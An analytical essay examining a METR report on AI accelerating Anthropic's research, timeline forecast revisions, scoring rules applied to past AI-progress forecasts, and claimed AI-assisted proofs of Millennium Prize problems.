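A doubling of overall progress implies a larger gain for researchers, and Ajeya Cotra has tried to work out how much larger. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), she reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. The company had said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

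In Cotra's argument, a company can make progress by training with more computation or by finding methods that get more out of the same computation. She calls the product of the two effective compute. If each normally contributes one unit of growth a year, the total is two. To double the total to four while computation still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods normally supply two thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

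Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so extra labour alone does not speed up the discovery of methods in proportion. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, which gives the formula

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment computation).

With the same amount of computation, nine times the labour triples the rate of progress in methods. A two- to threefold speed-up therefore needs the equivalent of four to nine times the labour.

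Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic used to keep up its pace by hiring and by buying more computers. When it advances faster, it also uses up the easy ideas faster, but its human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to hold the new pace. She estimates that after several months the required gain is roughly tenfold, but calls that number very uncertain.

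The uncertainty grows at every step. If methods normally supply half of progress, her first two steps give the following results across METR's range.

| Overall acceleration due to AI | Speed-up needed in methods | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.7× | 2.4× | 5.8× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× |

The result also depends on how much weight the formula gives labour. If the weight should be 60% instead of 50%, tripling the rate of discovery would take about 6 times the labour, and at 40% it would take about 16 times. Cotra observes that her tenfold figure fits the 12-fold staff reports surprisingly well, but the calculation could have fitted almost any report between 3-fold and 25-fold, and the staff reports are too weak as evidence to confirm it.

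Cotra's general conclusion is more robust than the number, because under any of these assumptions, doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. She stresses that a tenfold gain is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, since teams spend time coordinating.

She then considers what happens if better models speed researchers up further, leading to still better models. A simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This holds only if AI adds labour faster than ideas become harder to find, and she assumes both rates. The report's public evidence that AI will continue to do so is that METR did not find a bottleneck.

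### Evidence that outsiders cannot inspect

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about a hundred pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR could publish those conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

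Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its threshold.

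Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one, but METR's description is more cautious. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even after seeing all the evidence, METR's team disagreed among themselves, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

Some critics question METR's independence. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) emphasises METR's close ties to the industry and points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock-market launch, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A claim that AI is building better AI could please investors. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters also reports experts' concern that AI companies choose their own evaluators. METR relies on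 donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but companies give it access and free use of their models.

Anthropic also has an incentive to understate the acceleration, because crossing its threshold would oblige it to take costly precautions. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August did understate the acceleration at the time, which would be surprising if it were trying only to impress investors. Before the project began, METR's staff thought a marked acceleration was unlikely, because research normally gets harder and depends on computation. Most of those who worked on the project changed their minds, which makes their conclusion better evidence than if it had confirmed what they already believed.

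A reader can allow for the report's weaknesses by asking how likely such a report would be in each possible world. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to a fast world, in which AI soon takes over AI research, and 90% to a slow one, so her odds are 1 to 9. She thinks the chance of a large speed-up by now would be 40% in the fast world and 4% in the slow one. If she could observe a large speed-up directly, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and her odds would become 10 to 9, a 53% probability of a fast world.

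But she has only METR's report, and METR might have published a very similar one if the true speed-up were moderate. There is also a small chance it would have done so if there were hardly any speed-up.

| True speed-up | Chance in the fast world | Chance in the slow world | Chance of such a report | Probability of the fast world if she knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40% | 4% | 95% | 53% |
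| Moderate | 40% | 10% | 75% | 31% |
| Little or none | 20% | 86% | 10% | 3% |

She calculates how likely the report is in each world by multiplying the chance of each speed-up by the chance that it leads to such a report, then adding the results. This gives 0.38 + 0.30 + 0.02, or 70%, in the fast world and about 20% in the slow world. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so her odds become 3.5 to 9, and the probability of the fast world rises from 10% to 28%.

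The report nearly triples her probability, but only to about half of what direct observation would have justified. If Anthropic later published everything and the evidence settled the question, she would move to 53%, 31% or 3%, depending on the answer. These average 28% when weighted by how likely she now thinks each answer is.

Her answer depends most on the 20%, her estimate of the chance that such a report would appear in the slow world. With an estimate of 10%, she would reach 44%, and with 40%, she would reach 16%. People who argue about METR's independence are in effect arguing about this number, and it would help if they stated their own estimates.

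She should also avoid double counting what she already knew. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, and at 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. For someone who had accepted those figures, the report mainly adds confirmation from outside Anthropic, three more models and an estimate of AI's share.

### The AI Futures update of 10 November

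The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates within five days of METR's report. Its forecasters had given four reasons for a revision in April, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) names the METR report as the largest influence. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

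They first converted METR's results into a measure that their model uses, AI-attributable acceleration, which is how much faster capabilities advance because AI helps with the research. They got 1.7. Rough arithmetic gives the same answer, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in AECI's growth is about 0.7, and adding that to 1 gives 1.7. Anthropic also reported a 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, but that figure covers acceleration from all causes.

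This result was unlikely under their model. In forecasts less than three months old, even the most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026. The same version gave a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. SAR is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive during 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

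These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If a reader gave SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that assumption, and thought a substantial slowdown 30% likely, her overall probability would be 42% (60% of 70%) plus the chance that SAR arrived in 2027 despite a slowdown. The assumption could easily turn out to be false, since the AI Futures forecasters want such a slowdown and several company heads had endorsed one by then.

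They reached their new dates by several routes.

| Method | When it puts SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
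| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures model's runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The forecasters consider it fairly conservative to extend its growth in a straight line, because this assumes that automation adds no further acceleration. This method gives July or September, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the model's settings.

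The estimate from staff reports is the latest in the table, though it rests on the kind of evidence that METR distrusts most. The forecasters acknowledge that these reports may be too optimistic, but think that assuming exponential growth could be too cautious. The fourth method assumes that each additional point of capability has lately added more to research speed than the one before. It gives December if the staff reports are accurate, and July if AI had contributed almost nothing a year ago.

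Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep accelerating progress without a matching growth in chips. The more a reader doubts that condition, the less weight the date deserves.

The methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. All use recent data from Anthropic, two depend at least partly on its employees' reports, and the first and last are versions of the same model. If Anthropic's fast pace over the past year proves temporary, most of their estimates will be too early.

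The last method used the AI Futures model, which simulates many possible futures with different settings. The forecasters discarded every run that did not show METR's acceleration and looked at when SAR arrived in the rest. This is a legitimate way to apply Bayes' rule if the model's structure is sound and the acceleration really is 1.7. But even among Kokotajlo's runs, under 4% had an acceleration that high, so the answer depends on a small, unusual set of runs. In the typical run they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

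When the forecasters also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the model runs that still qualified showed slower growth. Uncertainty about the 1.7 figure would also matter. If Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3 and AI accounted for 80% of it, the AI-attributable figure would be about 1.24, and the model would have had much less to explain.

The forecasters considered whether different settings or changes to the model's structure could explain its failure, but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates is the effect of coding systems that fall just short of the automated coder. In the original model, a large speed-up depends on AI becoming capable enough, so the surprise could broadly mean either that the AI inside Anthropic is more capable than the model predicted, or that AI of a given capability speeds up research more than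 it does in the model.

The two explanations imply different dates for SAR. More capable AI brings SAR closer directly. If the speed-up instead comes from very good coding assistants, AI could double the pace of research while still lacking much of what it needs to replace the researchers. Faster research would still bring SAR forward, but by less. A filter that keeps the old structure favours the first explanation, because the model can match METR's number mainly by making the AI more capable.

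### Whether a large update reveals a mistake

Mowshowitz was little surprised by the report and changed his own view only slightly. He thinks anyone who needs to make a major update probably should, but that doing so "indicates you had previously made a mistake". The companies had been warning for months that their private information pointed to short timelines, and he thinks forecasters should already have asked what such information would look like and accounted for it. He was surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

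Conservation of expected evidence allows large updates. Events that a forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, so a single surprise can come from sound reasoning and bad luck.

The acceleration, if it happened, still counts against the model that produced the 4%. Suppose an outsider was 70% confident in that model and 30% confident in a rival model in which the chance of such an acceleration was 30%. Multiplying her confidence in each model by the chance it assigned gives 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.028 and 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so her confidence in the original model falls from 70% to about 24%. Mowshowitz is right that a mistake is the more likely explanation, provided that the report is correct about the acceleration and that someone had a reasonable rival model beforehand.

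His claim that the acceleration was foreseeable is harder to accept in full, because forecasters had good reason to discount what AI companies said about their own progress. But Anthropic had published a measured speed-up of at least 1.5 times with Opus 5.5. This came after the August AI Futures forecast but well before the METR report, so the forecasters could have made part of their November revision in September.

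Mowshowitz's lack of surprise would also be more informative if he had attached a number to it. He may have expected the result, but since he said so afterwards, readers cannot tell how confident he was or what he would have said if METR had found an acceleration of 1.1.

### Well-specified tasks and research judgement

METR's headline finding applies to well-specified tasks, but replacing human researchers requires more than the ability to do those. On 20 November METR published results from harder tests of public models. It had added longer and more open-ended tasks to its set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models are also getting harder to measure. Models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but were weaker where the work needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated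 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

Designing an evaluation is ordinary work for an AI researcher, so the failure fits poorly with the filtered AI Futures runs, in which AI already matched a median researcher's taste. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at this than the public ones METR tested. The result still supports the view that AI has sped up research mainly by doing the checkable parts faster, and is a reason to expect SAR somewhat later than in those runs.

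Data from other companies support a similar caution. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about AI's use in their own work. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted. Naam thinks the tests favour tidy problems and that real research is messier.

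Naam's evidence does not directly contradict METR's, because METR examined only Anthropic and Naam uses little or no data from that company, which has published less detail about its internal work. The two companies could be advancing at different speeds. AI could also be doubling the growth of benchmark scores while making slower progress on long, messy projects. The second possibility matters more for forecasting SAR, because a company could not dismiss its researchers while it still needed them to choose problems and recognise useful results.

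## Numerical forecasts of AI progress scored against results

The AI Futures forecasters could tell how badly their August model had failed because it had assigned a probability to METR's result. Nobody can score an AGI date this way until AGI arrives. But many of the same people have forecast benchmark scores, revenue and mathematical discoveries, and some of those forecasts can now be compared with the results.

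### Scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome,

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 7% to an event that happened scores (0.07 − 1)² = 0.865, when the worst possible score is 1. If the event had not happened, she would have scored 0.005. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began converting the score to a scale on which constant 50% answers earn 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains. The conversion doesn't change anyone's rank.

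A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect to do best on it only by stating her true probability. Suppose she believes the probability is q but reports p. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when she reports q. The second term is the measure of uncertainty that Augenblick and Rabin use, so an honest forecaster should expect a Brier score equal to her uncertainty.

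Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. If the score were the absolute difference between p and o, with lower scores being better, a forecaster who believed 30% would expect 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%, so she could improve her expected score by pretending to be certain.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and scores closer to zero are better. A 7% forecast of an event that happens scores ln 0.07 = −2.66. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), whose slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is zero only when p = q, so this rule is proper too. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score. Lowering the forecast for the same event from 7% to 1% changes the Brier score from 0.865 to 0.980, but the logarithmic score from −2.66 to −4.61, and a forecast of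 0% scores minus infinity. The difference between two people's logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. If one gave the event 28% and the other 7%, the result was four times as likely under the first person's forecast.

Forecasts of quantities, such as a test score, need a different rule. A 90th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the result has a 90% chance of falling below, and a median is the 50th percentile. For a forecast x of the quantile at level τ (0.5 for a median) and a result y, the quantile loss is

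τ(y − x) if the result is higher than the forecast, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if it is lower.

The loss for a median forecast is half its distance from the result. A median of 32 against a result of 94 has a loss of 0.5 × 62 = 31.

To see why the rule is proper, suppose the forecaster raises x by one point. Her penalty falls by τ if the result turns out higher and rises by 1 − τ if it turns out lower. The expected fall and rise are equal when the chance of a lower result is τ, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her true quantile.

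Scoring more than one quantile rewards forecasters who allowed for a surprise. Suppose two forecasters both had a median of 32, but one put the 90th percentile at 50 and the other put it at 90. If the result is 94, the first forecaster's loss on that quantile is 0.9 × (94 − 50) = 39.6, and the second's is 0.9 × (94 − 90) = 3.6.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025 and could skip any question. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. After 2025 ended, Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

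Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. Half thought high-level machine intelligence, a demanding milestone from the AI Impacts surveys, would arrive by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

The table's last two columns give the quantile loss of the group's median forecast and of a forecast of no change. The starting values are those known after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

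| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Loss of the median | Loss of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software fixes | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 10 | 23.5 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 6.3 | 24.1 |
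| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Americans who call computers and technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.69 | 0.09 |

Losses can be compared only within a row, because the rows use different units. The median did much better than "no change" on four of the five benchmarks and only slightly better on SWE-bench. It did almost eight times worse on public concern, which barely rose.

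Epoch AI read the reasons some respondents gave for their forecasts. Some felt that Cybench was hard but did not extend the trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking. Revenue was the largest surprise. AI Digest supplied an outdated starting figure, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

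The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official ratings of its models' dangers. The median respondent gave 60% for hacking ability, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three areas. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, so respondents would have done slightly better by answering 50% every time. This is weak evidence of poor judgement because it comes from only three questions about one company's ratings. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

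For each of the seven quantities in the table, between 111 and 149 people also gave an 80% interval. About 77% of these intervals contained the result, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. The share ranged from 87% for SWE-bench to 58% for revenue. This spread is unsurprising because each question has only one result, and an unusual result falls outside many intervals at once.

People with short timelines did no better than the rest on the five benchmarks. They had mostly forecast higher benchmark results, but those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had a mean forecasting score of −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later. Higher scores were better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A gap this large would appear about 39% of the time if both groups were equally good, so it is not good evidence that either group forecast better.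 Even a clear gap would have been hard to generalise from, because everybody forecast the same five results from the same year. Few respondents had very long timelines, so the comparison is mostly between people who expected the milestone around 2030 and people who expected it in the following decade.

#### How far one result moved the forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, reporting a FrontierMath score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. The median rose by roughly a third more than it should have. The later median was still much closer to the result, so overreacting somewhat was far better than ignoring the news. The comparison is imperfect because the two medians come from different people.

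Forecasters could do well without having seen o3. Cotra came third overall, and she registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced. Epoch AI's own analyst overreacted to o3 more than the respondents did. In May 2025 he expected the FrontierMath score to end the year clearly above 50%, and he now thinks he gave o3 too much weight.

#### Tests that changed during the year

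The results in the table are less exact than they look. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the loss of the median forecast. OSWorld's maintainers also altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about one task in ten relies on live web pages. The scores of 24.5% at the start of the year and 72.6% at the end therefore come from different versions of the test.

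For FrontierMath, the starting score came from OpenAI's own testing and the final one from Epoch AI's, which tends to give lower scores. The highest score o3 reached in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%. The RE-Bench result comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven problems, and newer models that might have done better had no result. Such details can raise or lower a forecaster's score by several points, regardless of how well the forecaster predicted AI progress.

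### Forecasts for the end of 2026

LEAP, the standing panel of experts and superforecasters, has asked its members about many of the same measures. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared his own and other panelists' forecasts with the latest results.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
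| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most panelists: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panelists: 4% | 5.7% |

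Todd's FrontierMath forecast already has a quantile loss of 31. He had expected scores on that benchmark to reach 97% only in 2030. His LiveCodeBench Pro forecast has a loss of 15. Most of the panel did worse on both benchmarks because they had expected less progress than he did. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

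In explaining his errors, Todd says that when he made his early forecasts, he didn't know whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older trend, so he often chose a number halfway between. That is a defensible median for someone who finds both trends plausible, but their interval should also be wide enough to include the faster trend. On both benchmarks, the result fell outside Todd's interval.

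Todd's other explanation is that he had not fully appreciated how exponential growth works. If the score on a hard test doubles at a steady pace, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who reads the first rise as a gain of two points will expect the next one to be about as small.

So far, the results for three of Todd's five panel forecasts are inside his intervals. If these were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more about 26% of the time. His record is therefore only weak evidence that his intervals were too narrow, though both misses were large and in the same direction.

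#### Forecasts that can fail early

A comparison made in October also favours people who predicted fast progress. In July, revenue passed the $90 billion that superforecasters had predicted, so their forecast was probably too low. Todd worries that his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies is too high, but nobody can be sure until the year ends.

The problem is worse for forecasts of dates. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a median date in 2028. About half will arrive before their median dates. By the end of 2026 perhaps 20 have arrived, all of them early. Anyone who grades only those 20 will conclude that she badly underestimated the pace of AI progress, even though her forecasts as a whole were well calibrated.

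The remedy is to wait until a deadline has passed and then grade every question that shares it, as AI Digest did. This may partly explain why its medians look so much better than LEAP's. But it can't explain a FrontierMath score 62 points above the forecast, which will be a large miss however the other questions turn out. ForecastBench, which continually compares forecasts by AI models and people, has a related problem. It has resolved only a fraction of its questions, and Good Judgment notes that these are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons.

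#### The economy

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that there have been none. In March 2025, he wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while".

That forecast was right, but people with short timelines and people with long ones had both made it. The quiet economy should therefore hardly change anyone's timeline, and the same is true of the Stockholm café's losses.

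### The 2022 tournament

AI forecasters had a longer record of underestimating progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to resolve. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

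| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts did better on all four questions, with an average logarithmic score of −1.55 against −2.60 for the superforecasters. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would make the results 65 times as likely on the experts' view of AI as on the superforecasters'.

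The four results are far from independent. Better language models raised the scores on all of these tests, so anyone who failed to foresee the improvement was bound to do badly on every question. If the results count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 2.8, the geometric mean of the four individual ratios. The right figure is between 2.8 and 65, probably nearer the lower end. AI Digest's five benchmarks aren't independent either, since models' scores on them tend to rise together.

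In both AI and climate technology, the tournament's experts expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters did, which may have helped them on the AI questions. It made them less accurate on climate. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also overestimated by more how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

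Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of people's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the extended trend. These programs had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Still, forecasters should have a specific reason for departing from a trend, and respondents who called a benchmark hard without looking at its past scores didn't have one.

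Earlier forecasts in a Metaculus prize tournament had a similar pattern. A researcher at Open Philanthropy found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation, AI publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The revenue forecasts for 2025 were instead too low, so forecasters began underestimating AI's commercial growth more recently than its test scores.

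### What counts as solving a famous problem

The largest recent surprise came in mathematics, and people disagree about how to score it. Todd reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that rank by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off". He had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than having a new idea.

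#### The Navier–Stokes equations

OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, that an internal system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether, under the equations for fluid motion, a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof concludes that it can. Quanta Magazine published *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) the same day.

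OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. This check shows that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to confirm that this statement correctly expresses the original problem and that the written proof makes the same argument as the code.

In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's code and paper do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a solution and the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In late November mathematicians still regarded the proof as apparently correct but not fully vetted, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

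On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same equations, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that their proof depends partly on a numerical certificate they had not released by 25 November.

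#### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude and released the same day, has stronger verification. He published it only as Lean code, in about 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct.

Specialists had already written the hypothesis into Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had vetted the wording. After Alpöge's release, dozens of people compiled his code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the library's statement. Several independently written programs then checked the proof itself. The communities published their confirmation four days before Hindustan Times reported, on 25 November, that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed the statement.

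The mathematician Rubinstein (2026) also reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own machine checks found no errors. But the proof is not yet understood. His draft explanation of the proof runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that he does not prove outright. Alpöge says he has not mastered all the mathematics in the proof.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 2 December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, and that its president said its rules came from "a pre-AI era". Those rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*.

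#### One forecast with opposite scores

Todd's 7% forecast can therefore be very bad or almost perfect, depending on the wording of the question.

| What has to happen by December 2027 | Status in early December 2026 | Brier score of a 7% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A company announces a solution with a proof | Happened in September | 0.865 |
| Independent checkers confirm a formal proof of the accepted statement | Happened in November | 0.865 |
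| Mathematicians understand and accept a written proof | Undecided | Not yet known |
| The Clay Institute awards the prize under its present rules | Impossible in time, because of the two-year wait | 0.005 |

The second criterion seems the best one for a forecast about what AI can do, because an announcement could be wrong and the two-year wait depends on the institute's procedures. By that criterion, Todd's forecast scores 0.865 on the Brier scale and −2.66 on the logarithmic scale. His verdict on himself is still a little harsh, because it would take several such misses, on questions that don't share a cause, to show that he is badly calibrated.

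The researchers' median of 2054 has a quantile loss of 14 years if the event happened in 2026. Their forecast may have been nearly the same as Todd's, even though this loss sounds far worse than Todd's error. If the researchers thought the yearly chance was constant, a median about 29 years away implies a 2.3% chance each year. Over the 28 months from August 2025, when Todd joined LEAP, to December 2027, that adds up to about 5%, close to Todd's 7%.

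Such a question also needs a definition of "AI". OpenAI credits its Navier–Stokes proof to an internal AI system. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work, while Claude supplied key steps that went beyond his knowledge. A forecaster who had predicted that AI would solve a great problem alone could reasonably say that only the Navier–Stokes proof counts.

People can call a problem "solved" when only half of it is. In October OpenAI announced that a model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result in November. The Millennium problem also requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles, which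 remains open. A forecast question about complete solutions should not count this result.

### From benchmark accuracy to AGI dates

A good record of forecasting benchmarks may not show whom to trust about AGI, because the best available test found no connection between accuracy and a related kind of long-range forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter.

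An AGI date depends on how quickly a forecaster expects benchmark scores to rise and on how much they think a high score means for real work. Benchmark results test only the first judgement. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, whose timelines are much longer. The two differ largely over whether benchmarks are a good guide to progress towards AGI, so both could predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree about the date by decades.

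Suppose two people each gave very fast benchmark progress a 20% chance. The first person put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% with fast progress and 5% without it, or 14% overall. The second put it at 10% with fast progress and 2% without it, or 3.6% overall. If benchmarks then rise very fast, both should raise their AGI forecasts, to 50% and 10%. Their benchmark forecasts earn identical scores, so an outsider can't use those scores to choose between their AGI forecasts.

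The proofs of 2026 leave the same judgement open. According to Understanding AI, the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. To be graded on that judgement, a forecaster also has to predict results on practical work, such as whether an AI-run shop will make a profit by a given date.

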